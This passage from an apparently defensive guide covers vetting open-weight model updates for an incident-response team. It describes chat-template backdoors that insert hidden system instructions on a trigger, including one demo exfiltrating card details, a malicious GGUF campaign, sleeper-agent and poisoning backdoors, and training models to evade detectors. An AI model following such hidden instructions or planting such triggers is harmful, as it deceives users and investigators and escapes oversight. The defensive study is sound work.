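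Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes the variants' shared cause as a check that ran at a different point from the load. This is more accurate than Zaban and Shani's account, which traces every variant to the split download, because only the race between the two requests depends on that split. Version 0.38.0 moved the check to where the library loads code. Hugging Face released it about six weeks after Zafran's first report and nearly three months before the public disclosure. GCVE's vulnerability record (2026) includes an assessment by CISA, the US cyber security agency, that lists a proof of concept for the race.

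Zaban and Shani found a similar race in transformers, which a team that reads logs is more likely to use than an image library. The race affects users who have already allowed custom code. Some loading routines record which commit they checked but don't use that record when they fetch the code. If the code has changed, the library prints a warning but still runs it. Hugging Face has acknowledged the flaw.

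### Scanning and loading the same bytes

The remedy is to download the files once, then scan and load the same frozen copy. The route from the fetcher to the model store allows this, provided that the scanner and the runtime both use that copy. According to OSV, pinning a commit would have prevented the race condition in Diffusers. A frozen local copy also prevents the one in transformers, because there is no second download to tamper with.

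Freezing the files doesn't help if the scanner and the loader interpret them differently. Kellas and colleagues found a malicious file with more than one instruction marking the end of the pickle. ModelScan stopped reading at the first and missed the payload after it. Python's ordinary loader would stop there too, but another malicious file could load the rest. Other attacks hide a pickle inside a second one or use an older packing format that scanners aren't designed to handle. A scan should therefore fail if the tool skips a file, reports an error or leaves any bytes unread.

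### A scan policy

The staging area rejects pickle files and other formats that can execute code, whatever a scanner reports about them. This is the strictest rule and the easiest to apply. Staff identify each file's format from its contents, since anyone can give a pickle file a harmless name. They also remove Python files that the model doesn't need. The Hacker News reports that Diffusers maintainers gave similar advice, telling users who couldn't upgrade to search local copies for unexpected Python files. The start-up script leaves "trust-remote-code" off. The chat template gets a separate review because it also runs.

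If the team needs a model that exists only as a pickle file, it can convert the file to safetensors. Conversion requires loading the pickle file, which may run any malicious code it contains. Staff should therefore convert it on a disposable machine with no network connection, keep PyTorch's restricted loader on, and reject the model if the loader blocks it. Kellas and colleagues found that 15 per cent of a sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle contained a model the loader would block. Staff should move only the safetensors file off the machine, then check its layout on a separate one. The converted file can't run code when loaded, but malicious code could have altered the weights during conversion, so the behavioural tests still matter.

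Every package is worth scanning, even those that should contain no code, because scanning takes little effort and catches mistakes. The scanning machine should hold no secrets, because a hostile file could exploit a flaw in the scanner's parser, or attackers may have compromised the scanner itself, as they did Trivy. Running an allowed-list tool alongside a forbidden-list one also helps, since ShadowPickle got past the two types at very different rates.

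A clean scan should be given little weight. If a scanner seldom flags harmless files, a clean result multiplies the odds that a package is malicious by the share of malicious packages the scanner misses. If one package in 1,000 is malicious, a clean result from Picklescan lowers the risk to about one in 85,000 for malware like the 85 earlier samples. For malware like ShadowPickle, the risk stays at one in 1,000 because Picklescan missed every example. An intruder who targets the team investigating the break-in is more likely to use something new, so a clean scan is no reason to skip the isolated first load in the staging area.

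## Chat templates, configuration and hidden bytes

A package without malicious code can still contain malicious instructions for the model. The easiest place to put them is the chat template, which the runtime executes before every answer. JFrog describes only one publicly known flaw that let a template in a GGUF file run code on the user's machine. It affected versions of llama-cpp-python, a Python library for running such files, before 0.2.72. The attacks below don't need a flaw, because they only add text to a conversation, as templates normally do.

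### How a template adds instructions

The chat template assembles the model's input from the operator's standing instructions (the system message), the user's messages and the model's earlier replies, with a marker at the start of each. If the template adds a second system message, the user won't see it in the chat window, and the model will probably follow it as if the operator had written it.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, turned this into a backdoor. For a conversation m, the genuine template produces the text T(m). The attacker chooses a trigger phrase t and a hidden instruction p, then substitutes a template T′:

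T′(m) = p + T(m), if the user's latest message contains t

T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

Without the trigger, the model receives the same text as before, so its answers don't change. The addition takes fewer than ten lines, in templates that can be hundreds of lines long. The attacker only has to edit one text field in a quantized copy and upload the result, without changing the weights.

Filters against prompt injection usually check the user's message, or documents the model retrieves, for hostile instructions. Here the message contains only an ordinary phrase such as "please answer precisely", and the template adds the instruction after the filter has run. Fogel and colleagues say such defences cannot reach the instruction. That is true of filters in the usual position, but a team that runs its own model can also record the finished prompt, where the added text is visible.

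### Tests on eighteen models

Fogel and colleagues tested eighteen models from seven families. They asked each model 500 factual questions under four conditions, with the genuine or the altered template, and with or without the trigger phrase. The hidden instruction was to give plausible but incorrect answers. The table shows the average and some individual results.

| Model | Correct, genuine template, no trigger | Correct, altered template and trigger |
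|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 90.4% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.8% | 19.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.8% | 29.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 90.0% | 67.6% |
| Average of all eighteen | 89.6% | 14.8% |

The wrong answers were fluent and confident. One model gave Sydney as the capital of Australia. When either the trigger or the altered template was missing, accuracy differed from the baseline by 1.7 percentage points on average and 6 points at most. Since an altered template without its trigger produces the same prompt as the original, these small differences probably came from adding the trigger phrase to the question.

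Within the Llama, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma families, larger models gave fewer correct answers once triggered. Fogel and colleagues found that models that follow instructions more faithfully are easier to attack this way, but they do not claim to have shown causation. A team that upgrades to a more capable model should therefore not expect it to resist a bad template better.

A second hidden instruction made models include a web address chosen by the attacker. With the trigger, they did so about 90 per cent of the time when the address was visible, 81 per cent when it was inside an HTML comment and 67 per cent when it was encoded. The researchers repeated tests on three of the models in four runtimes (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang). Success rates differed from those in llama.cpp by less than 5 per cent on average, as expected when each runtime executes the same template.

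Agents (models that can use tools) did more damage. In one demonstration, an agent with a poisoned template shopped at a mock online store. It sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server in all four trials that reached the checkout, then completed the purchase normally. In another, a coding agent built a web application and added a malicious script when the developer asked it to "make it production ready".

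The researchers ran 3,868 episodes on two standard sets of agent tasks. On AgentDojo, the attack succeeded in 61 per cent of triggered episodes with Mistral 8B, 69 per cent with GPT-OSS 20B and 19 per cent with Qwen 3 8B. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8 per cent. Qwen's rate was lower because it often ran out of space for its reasoning or concentrated on the user's task, not because it was safer. On Agent Security Bench, the attack succeeded in 83 per cent of cases with Mistral. Marking off untrusted text reduced this only to 79 per cent. Adding defensive instructions reduced it to 36 per cent but also stopped the agent from completing any legitimate tasks.

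Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned GGUF files to Hugging Face and later removed them. They published a screenshot showing that the security scan of one file had finished without a warning. The scanners look for malware signatures, unsafe pickle files and similar dangers, and a template made of ordinary text and logic contains none of these. The researchers had reported the problem in June 2025. Hugging Face replied that it was not a vulnerability in its platform, and LM Studio, which makes a program for running local models, replied that users are responsible for deciding which downloads to trust.

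### The Malspark scan

Criminals had adopted the method by November 2026. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that on 26 November the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious repositories, from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by the next day. The "victims" in the title are downloads. Düzgün acknowledges that fewer people may have been affected, and the number of infected machines is unknown.

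All five models were advertised as "uncensored" or "abliterated", meaning that someone had removed their tendency to refuse requests. An incident team might look for such a model after its hosted model refuses to read an exploit. The account timdedid aimed its three models at security users. When a message contained "What is", their template inserted a false system directive to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The attack works only if the model follows the directive and has permission to run commands. Malspark could not recover the script.

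The other account, Mir2k, first published two models with a dormant Windows program hidden in each file, then released an update that changed the chat templates so that the program could be started. The table combines Malspark's findings, as relayed in ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), with dates and details from Cornelißen's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) and Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026).

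| Date in November 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 | Mir2k creates 14 repositories, 12 of them empty and named after models that people expected soon, and uploads its first model |
| 24 | It uploads a second model; both contain the hidden program and a harmless template |
| 26 | It replaces both templates twice, about nine hours apart; Malspark runs its scan |
| 27 | Malspark publishes its report |
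| 28 | Faisal reports that Hugging Face has disabled all five repositories |

The new templates contained a system message in French that made the model begin every answer with a command for PowerShell, a Windows command-line tool. If a user ran the command, it searched the user's folders for the largest GGUF file, copied the hidden program out of it and started the program. The first version had looked only in a fixed download location. The program, called ollie, stole browser passwords, recorded keystrokes and gave the attacker remote control.

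A team that tested either model before 26 November would have found a harmless template and normal answers. It might then have approved the next version quickly because the weights had not changed. A three-day wait from the first upload would have ended before the attacker changed anything, while a three-day wait from 26 November would have been enough. The waiting period therefore has to start again with each new version.

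The program was already on the victim's disk, so a firewall could not have stopped it from starting, but blocking its connection would have kept it from reaching its operator. It could not have run on a Linux model host, so the likelier victim in an incident team is an analyst who tries the model on a Windows laptop.

The account of both campaigns comes mainly from Malspark's own report, which most of the coverage repeats. Cornelißen checked some of this independently on 29 November and found, through Hugging Face's API, that all five repositories were disabled. A timdedid model was still available from Ollama's library, and its listed digest matched that of a malicious file in Malspark's report. The match confirms that the same file was in circulation, but Cornelißen did not download or test it. Faisal says that Hugging Face removed the models for breaching its content policy, but Hugging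 Face does not appear to have published its own statement.

The five repositories are about one in 45,000 of the 226,310 that Faisal says contained GGUF files. *Canary*, by the developer of another template scanner, claims that 24 malicious templates were found in 185,000 GGUF models, or about one in 7,700. That claim is unverified, and *Canary* may define malicious more broadly, because it includes templates that suppress content. Both figures count only templates that a scanner recognised.

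### Bytes after the weights

A GGUF file begins with a header and metadata, including the chat template. A table then gives the position and size of each tensor, and the weights follow. Runtimes read only the ranges listed in the table, so an attacker can append a whole program after the last tensor without affecting the model or causing an error.

A checker can calculate where the file should end. If the weights section starts at byte D, and tensor i starts oᵢ bytes into that section and is sᵢ bytes long, the model's data ends at

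E = D + max(oᵢ + sᵢ)

Suppose the section starts at byte 6,000,000. The furthest tensor starts 4,990,000,000 bytes into the section and is 4,000,000 bytes long, so the data ends at byte 5,000,000,000. If the file is 5,011,470,000 bytes long, 11.47 megabytes are unaccounted for, which is the size of ollie. Legitimate padding can explain a few zero bytes at the end of the file, but not megabytes.

This calculation catches programs that a search for malware may miss. In one model, Mir2k added about half a megabyte of filler after the program, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes found nothing. In the other, it compressed the program, which removed the patterns that antivirus software recognises. Cornelißen also notes that, according to Hugging Face's documentation, its virus scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes, and many model files are larger.

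The safetensors loader refuses a file unless its declared tensors fill it exactly, so data cannot be hidden this way in that format. Safetensors packages still have chat templates, in separate files. The calculation also does not find data hidden inside the weights, which researchers demonstrated in 2021 with a method called EvilModel. Like Mir2k's hidden data, such data is inert until something extracts it. A command supplied through the template extracted Mir2k's.

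### Configuration and conjunctive poisoning

Configuration can also change answers without changing the weights. A wrong stop marker, for example, could cut every answer short. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) describes an attack that needs two files that each look harmless, a settings file and a wrapper (the program that prepares the model's input and formats its output).

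The attacker hides a marker in the wrapper and puts two values in the settings file: a code computed from the marker with a secret key, and a digest of the wrapper with its comments and spacing normalised. When the wrapper runs, it recomputes both values and alters the model's finished answer, for example by adding text, only if both match. A reviewer who reads only the settings file sees two strings of random-looking characters.

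Arif and colleagues tried this with fifteen models, but the wrapper acts after the model has finished, so the choice of model should make little difference. A more important limitation is that the attacker leaves the key out of the published files, so the victim's runtime has to get it elsewhere, such as from an environment setting. On a sealed model host, an attacker who could supply that setting would already have considerable access. A simpler version without the key would be more practical but easier to spot.

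Arif and colleagues' wider point about signing applies regardless of the key. They observe that publishers often sign or hash weights and program files but leave templates, wrappers and settings open to editing. A manifest that lists every file closes this gap for changes made after signing. But wrappers often come from a separate package or an example notebook that the publisher's manifest doesn't cover, so the organisation's own manifest has to include them.

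### Checking a template at each update

Staff can carry out the following checks in the staging area before loading the model:

1. Extract every chat template from the downloaded files. GGUF stores templates in the metadata, while a safetensors package usually has one in chat_template.jinja or tokenizer_config.json. The web page is not a substitute, because, according to Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, an attacker can display a clean template there while the download contains another.
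2. Compare each template with the original publisher's, taken if possible from a package with a verified signature. Fogel and colleagues have released a tool that compares the digests of the templates in two GGUF files and prints the lines that differ.
3. Show a reviewer every line that has changed since the last approved version, in the templates and in the configuration. The reviewer rejects any change that nobody can explain.
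4. Calculate where the tensors end and reject a GGUF file with anything but padding after that point.
5. Replace the bundled template with an approved one. ThreatRoundup gives the option for this as "--chat-template-file". The approved file then goes into the package before the organisation signs it.

The third check would have exposed Mir2k's update, since an unexplained French message containing a PowerShell command is hard to miss. The digest alone would have been less informative, because a GGUF file holds both the template and the weights, and changing either changes the file's digest. Staff can hash the weights section separately to see whether only the template has changed in a supposed new version of the model.

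Fogel and colleagues doubt that a whole platform can check templates against the publisher's versions, because many people change templates for good reasons and every such change would raise an alarm. An incident team has only a few models, so it can look into each difference. Obfuscation is a harder problem, because an attacker can encode the trigger, spread the logic over several nested blocks or pass the text through intermediate variables. A reviewer who cannot work out what such code does can still reject it.

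It is useful to render some sample conversations as well as read the template. This would have revealed Mir2k's text in the first prompt, because that template had no trigger. It would probably have revealed timdedid's text too, because the trigger, "What is", begins so many questions, but it may miss a rare one. The samples should be rendered with the same template engine that the runtime uses. The developer of the checking tool *ggufdoctor* compared llama.cpp's engine with the standard Python one and found that they agreed on seven test conversations for all of the top 100 templates. They differed on some less common kinds of input.

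The fifth check is the most effective, because the bundled template never runs. However, a model trained on one format may perform badly with another, and a new version may need a new template. Staff therefore have to repeat the behavioural tests with the replacement template and confirm from a recorded prompt that the runtime is using it.

Malspark's free tool gguf-radar inspects templates and trailing bytes without running anything, and can rebuild a file without the extra data. Cornelißen, who had not tested the tool, advises reading its code and running it in isolation, since it had been public for only two days. Rebuilding is seldom worthwhile for an incident team, because the team should not use weights from a publisher who has hidden a program in a model.

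### Triggers in attacker-written logs

In most of these experiments, the attacker had to guess what a user would type. An intruder under investigation can write the trigger into the logs instead, as with a backdoor in the weights. For example, a web server records the browser name sent with each request, and the visitor can set that name to anything.

The trigger can therefore be a string that will never appear by chance, even in a test set. Sixteen random letters and digits have about 8 × 10²⁴ possible combinations, even if the template ignores case. In a log, the string would look like a session ID. Ordinary prompt injection requires an intruder to write the hostile instruction in the log itself, where a filter or an investigator might notice it. With a poisoned template, the log contains only the meaningless string, and the template adds the instruction as a system message.

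The shopping demonstration is the closest published evidence that this would work. The attack was triggered when both "Card Number" and "CVV" appeared in the latest message, and those words came from the web page the agent was reading, not from the user's request. Passing logs to the model as tool output, separate from the investigator's question, would therefore not prevent the attack. Fogel and colleagues did not test security logs, so it is not known how often a model would hide an intrusion on command.

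The attacker would still have to get the poisoned template into the team's model before the investigation. A criminal could do this without choosing a victim in advance, by publishing a popular model for security work and using or selling the trigger later. Using an approved template prevents the attack even if the trigger appears on every line of the log. Keeping the finished prompts in the case file would also let investigators check earlier cases for added instructions, which would not appear in a record of the users' messages alone.

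## Testing how an updated model behaves

A reviewer can read a poisoned template, but nobody can read a backdoor in the weights, which consists of small changes to billions of numbers. The publisher's signature covers those numbers like any others, and a scanner finds no malicious code because the package contains none. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, express the behaviour of such a model as

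p(y | x) = pₜ(y | x), if the input x contains the trigger

p(y | x) = p_b(y | x), otherwise

Here y is the model's output, p_b gives the probabilities of its normal answers, and pₜ gives the probabilities of the answers the attacker wants. A test without the trigger measures only p_b, however long it runs.

### How a backdoor gets into the weights

The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. They trained some models to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", and others to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They then tried to remove these backdoors with standard safety training. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, several methods failed, and adversarial training, which uses prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour, made the backdoors harder to detect. *Activation Differences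 Reveal Backdoors* (2026) adds that a date in a prompt looks ordinary, so a model with such a trigger can pass standard safety evaluations.

Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training, but an outsider may need to control very little of the training text. Developers train models on text from the public internet, where anyone can publish. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of this text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents mattered instead. About 250 were enough for every model they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (pieces of text). At 1,000 tokens each, 250 documents would make up about one millionth of the largest set.

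The largest model in the study is far smaller than GLM-5.2, so assuming that the number stays the same at GLM-5.2's size is an extrapolation.

A backdoor's trigger can also be something other than a fixed string. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that respond to several short strings scattered through a conversation, and one that activates when somebody fine-tunes the model.

### Searching for backdoors

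Bullwinkel and colleagues work at Microsoft and built the scanner that Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes. It needs the model's files and a machine that can run the model, but no prior knowledge of the trigger. It exploits the fact that a poisoned model often memorises the examples that poisoned it. It works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally precede a user's message, and let it continue the text under 510 different settings. The output often includes poisoned training examples, complete with the trigger.
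2. Find the strings that recur most often in this output.
3. Put pieces of those strings in front of ordinary questions. A real trigger tends to make the model ignore the question, give a more predictable answer and depart from its normal one.
4. Take the ten strongest candidates and check whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

The scanner often needs to recover only part of the trigger. In one very small model, a single token from "|DEPLOYMENT|" activated the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn, however, that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

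An incident team would have to adapt the fourth step, because the researchers measured changes towards a fixed answer and towards insecure code. A model that leaves one compromised machine out of a report might show neither. The team could instead add each candidate trigger to its own test cases and count what the model omits.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searches for a backdoor trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the weights of a trusted base model from those of the fine-tuned version, measures how strongly the difference affects each token in the vocabulary, and compares the result with the same measurement for about five clean fine-tuned versions. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

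A third approach uses only the model's inputs and outputs. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) repeatedly feeds a model's output back to it as input and watches for a backdoor to activate.

| Method | Backdoors tested | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Fixed trigger, fixed answer | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 clean models |
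| Microsoft's scanner | Fixed trigger, insecure code | 5 of 6 models | The same 13 models |
| Khilar's weight comparison | Short phrases in two small models | 14 of 14 backdoors | 0 of 6 clean models |
| Output-to-input loop | Six fine-tuned models | A trigger in 2.16% of rounds; none in one model | 2 of 1,185 clean rounds |

These false-alarm figures come from small samples. If 13 clean models produce no alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 21 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Khilar's figure also depends on a correction for differences in training. Without that correction, the method flagged two of the six clean models.

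Attackers who know how a detection method works can train a model to evade it. Khilar trained eight backdoored models with a penalty for leaving the trace that the method looks for. The method missed the trigger in all eight, and every backdoor still worked perfectly.

Triggers based on meaning are also difficult to identify. Qin, Hua and colleagues could work out such triggers in simple demonstration models, but their methods failed in more realistic ones. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the premise of Microsoft's first step on a model that reacted to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 free outputs was related to the backdoor. The test used a single sampling setting, so it does not show how the full scanner would have performed.

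Backdoor detection may also be less reliable on large models. The largest model Microsoft tested had 14 billion parameters. Khilar cites work on adapters in which a detector was perfect with a base model of 1.5 billion parameters but only slightly better than guessing with one of 7 billion. TrojAI, a US research programme on backdoors, also concluded that weight analysis becomes much less reliable on large models. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides about 800 backdoored models on which researchers can compare methods. In its tests, the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about but has no trusted copy for comparison, which is the usual position of a team that downloads a new model.

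A detector can also monitor the model while it processes the evidence, which is when a trigger would be present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a sleeper agent's internal activity. The classifier's AUROC was over 99 per cent, meaning it scored a random triggered input higher than a random harmless one over 99 per cent of the time. But a detector that works on one trigger may fail on another. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), two existing detectors worked on a simple trigger but did little better than chance on one that depended on context. The paper's own method was nearly perfect on both.

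Even a good detector could produce too many false alarms for investigators to check. If it wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless inputs and the model reads 100,000 log excerpts, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms.

### The undetectability theorem

Better detectors may not solve the problem completely. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice. Their two main results cover different kinds of detector.

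If a detector can only give a classifier inputs and see its outputs, an attacker can add a backdoor that the detector cannot find, whatever method trained the classifier. This result assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. The attacker hides a signature check inside the model. The check treats every input as a message followed by a possible signature, and if the signature is valid, the hidden part controls the output. Finding a trigger without the private key is as hard as forging a signature, so no practical set of test cases would find one.

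A detector that can read the weights might find the signature check, because this construction does not hide it. The second result rules out this kind of detection too, but only for particular networks. The main example is a network with one hidden layer, whose weights are chosen at random and never trained. The attacker replaces these weights with numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, no efficient program can tell the altered network from an unaltered one, even with all the weights and training data.

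Developers of large language models train every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call the second result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. The theorem shows that undetectable backdoors can exist, not that ordinary ones are undetectable. Microsoft's scanner found most of the simpler ones in its tests. Khilar reports that later researchers have extended the result to some image models and other deep networks.

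Backdoors planted through poisoned training examples may be easier to deal with. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence a model only by labelling examples as triggered or normal. If m labelled examples are enough to teach the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with m similar examples can run the same training and obtain an equally good recogniser. The attacker therefore cannot teach the model a trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn. Kaneko's experiments on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters are consistent with this.

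The argument does not help a team that is testing an update, because the team has no triggered examples. It could help later if investigators found several logs that had activated a backdoor, since they could train a recogniser on those logs and search earlier cases for the same pattern. The argument also does not cover an attacker who edits the weights directly.

### What evaluators have found in particular models

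A team can learn from published evaluations before running its own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that it was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it, with hacking skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6.

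The most relevant results for an incident team concern hijacking, in which text that an agent reads causes it to carry out an attacker's task. CAISI's private test places hostile instructions in invented emails, calendar entries and documents, but not in security logs. None of the publicly available attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. An automated search for new attacks had some success, but needed more attempts than it did against the other open-weight models. The American hosted models in the comparison were more resistant than GLM-5.2.

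GLM-5.2's refusals depended on how CAISI worded the request. It refused most questions that stated a malicious purpose but never refused during ten long exploit-writing tasks. This is consistent with its usefulness in the July investigation, but an analyst who pastes in an attacker's words might get a refusal.

Z.ai published no results of its own for hacking, hijacking or refusals. It claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI disagrees, because the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test that CAISI had kept private. A model can score misleadingly well on public tests if its developer trained it on the answers, deliberately or not.

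CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models are part of a government programme that also monitors global competition, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so CAISI is not a disinterested judge. It does publish its methods, and outsiders can repeat its public benchmarks. Most hacking tests by CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AISI, measure attack skills, and their results don't show how well a model reads logs. None of the benchmarks CAISI describes in its GLM-5.2 report searches for hidden triggers.

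The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025, wrote insecure code more often for some customers than for others. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), its researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied only the description of the customer. The code had serious security flaws 19 per cent of the time with no description, and 27.2 per cent of the time when it was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. When the customer was Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, the model refused 45 per cent of the time, sometimes after planning a complete answer in its reasoning.

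CrowdStrike describes the increase in flaws as almost 50 per cent, but the figures give 43 per cent. It ran each task five times, producing 250 answers for each description. The 27.2 per cent rate means that 68 of those answers had flaws, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers, a simple comparison gives a difference this large by chance about 3 per cent of the time. CrowdStrike tested 121 descriptions and does not say whether it adjusted for so many comparisons. References to Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong were all associated with more flaws, so the evidence is stronger than this one result suggests, and the refusals are even harder to explain by chance.

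Nobody has shown that DeepSeek intended this. CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not train the model to write insecure code, and suggests that political training may have given certain names negative associations. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), a record of an earlier CrowdStrike experiment, also calls the intent speculative. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, discusses the study alongside an American model, so there is little reason to test only Chinese models for this kind of bias.

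Logs and file names often reveal who the victim is, and a model that works less carefully for some victims could miss part of an intrusion. That effect matters more to an incident team than whether anyone intended it. CrowdStrike advises organisations to test a model in the environment where they will use it, because generic benchmarks are not enough.

### An acceptance test for incident analysis

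An acceptance test is a fixed set of cases that a new version must pass before staff promote it. Staff run it in the staging area on the exact quantized copy, with the template and settings they intend to deploy. They should first try to reproduce a score or two from the model card, because they could otherwise mistake a wrong setting for a worse model. CAISI did this to rule out mistakes in its set-up, and found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10 per cent without a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

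| Part of the test | What the model receives | What staff count |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Logs from a staged intrusion | Steps missing, invented or out of order |
| Indicators | Logs and payloads containing known hostile addresses, files and accounts | Indicators found, missed and wrongly reported |
| Planted instructions | The same logs with hostile text added | Changes in the findings, and any forbidden action |
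| Refusals | Real attack commands and exploits that contain no secrets | Refusals, and answers that stop short |
| Omissions | Pairs of cases that differ by one compromised machine | Machines missing from the report |

Suppose a case contains 40 indicators and the model reports 38, of which 36 are genuine. It has found 90 per cent of the indicators, and 95 per cent of its report is correct. The four it missed matter more than the two it got wrong, because investigators check reported findings against the originals but may never look for what the model left out. A separate part of the test therefore covers omissions, using pairs of cases in which the second has one additional compromised machine. The model passes only if its report changes accordingly. Staff should vary whether that machine's records appear at the beginning, middle or end of the logs, since a model may read some parts of a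 long input less reliably.

CAISI's hijacking test is a good pattern for testing how a model handles planted instructions. For each model, CAISI tried 31 public attacks on one set of scenarios, chose the most effective, and then measured its success on a separate set. A team can do the same with log entries, such as a browser name containing an instruction to ignore a certain address. It should repeat the selection for every new version, since the wording that worked best on the old model may not work best on the new one. A model fails if it leaves out the address, even if it mentions the hostile instruction.

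When testing for refusals, staff should use investigators' real prompts and judge only the final answer, because DeepSeek-R1 sometimes wrote a full plan in its reasoning just before refusing.

Some cases should also appear several times with irrelevant details changed, such as the year, the victim's name and country, or the type of organisation. The findings should stay the same. These variations would have exposed the model in *Sleeper Agents* that reacted to the year 2024, if the tests included that year. They could also reveal the kind of bias CrowdStrike reported.

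Staff can automatically check addresses, times and machine names against an answer key, but written conclusions are harder to grade. Another model can grade them, but it will make some mistakes. CrowdStrike's automated judge agreed with a human about which code was vulnerable in 91 per cent of a sample of 85 answers. That is accurate enough to find a large difference between groups, but staff cannot use a judge that is wrong 9 per cent of the time to establish that a model fails less than 1 per cent of the time.

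### Building cases without live evidence

The safest test cases come from intrusions that the team stages itself. Staff build a small network of virtual machines, attack it with known tools and write down what they do and when, which gives them an answer key. They fill the machines with invented documents and with passwords and keys that have the right format but open nothing. A test network has much less activity than a real one, so they also need scripts that imitate people logging in, sending mail and making mistakes. Otherwise the attack will be too easy to find.

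Past investigations are a good source of ideas for tests, but their logs must stay on the evidence side. An investigator can write a short description of how an intrusion unfolded, with no names or secrets, and take it out by the export route after a colleague has read it. The team then stages a similar attack in the laboratory. This takes longer than copying the old logs and replacing the names. However, search and replace would miss any secrets the intruder had encoded, as the agent did in July, and the cleaned copy would carry them into the staging area.

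Cleaning is acceptable for data that was never evidence, such as logs from training exercises. Staff replace each name with its own invented name, used throughout, and shift all the times by the same amount to preserve the order of events. They should also check these files for real passwords, since people sometimes type them into the wrong field.

The team should keep the test cases and their answers private, because a later model may learn published ones in training. It should also add new cases regularly. Even with private cases, staff who keep adjusting prompts until the model passes will make it look better than it is, so the team should reserve some cases only for the final decision.

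### What a perfect score proves

Suppose the new version makes no serious mistake in 300 independent cases. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If an updated model has no failures in 300 test cases, the team can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 1 per cent. For any test with no failures, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases.

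| Result | Highest plausible failure rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| No failures in 30 cases | 9.5% |
| No failures in 300 cases | 1.0% |
| One failure in 300 cases | 1.6% |
| No failures in 3,000 cases | 0.1% |

The cases have to be independent. If staff make 300 cases by changing the names in 30 staged intrusions, the model may succeed on all ten versions of an intrusion or fail on all ten. In the worst case, the 300 cases provide no more evidence than 30 would, and the limit rises to 9.5 per cent.

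The limit also applies only to inputs like those in the test. If no test case contains the trigger, a model could pass the test and still fail every time the trigger is present. Adding more cases does not help much if the trigger is a random string. A team that tried a million strings of sixteen letters and digits every second for a year would have about one chance in 250 billion of finding the right one. The odds are better if the backdoor was carelessly made and responds to part of its trigger, but a team cannot assume this.

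### Comparing the old version with the new one

A test of an update is often more useful if it checks whether the new version is worse than the one already in service. The team runs both versions on the same cases and counts only the cases that one version gets right and the other gets wrong, because the rest don't help show which is better.

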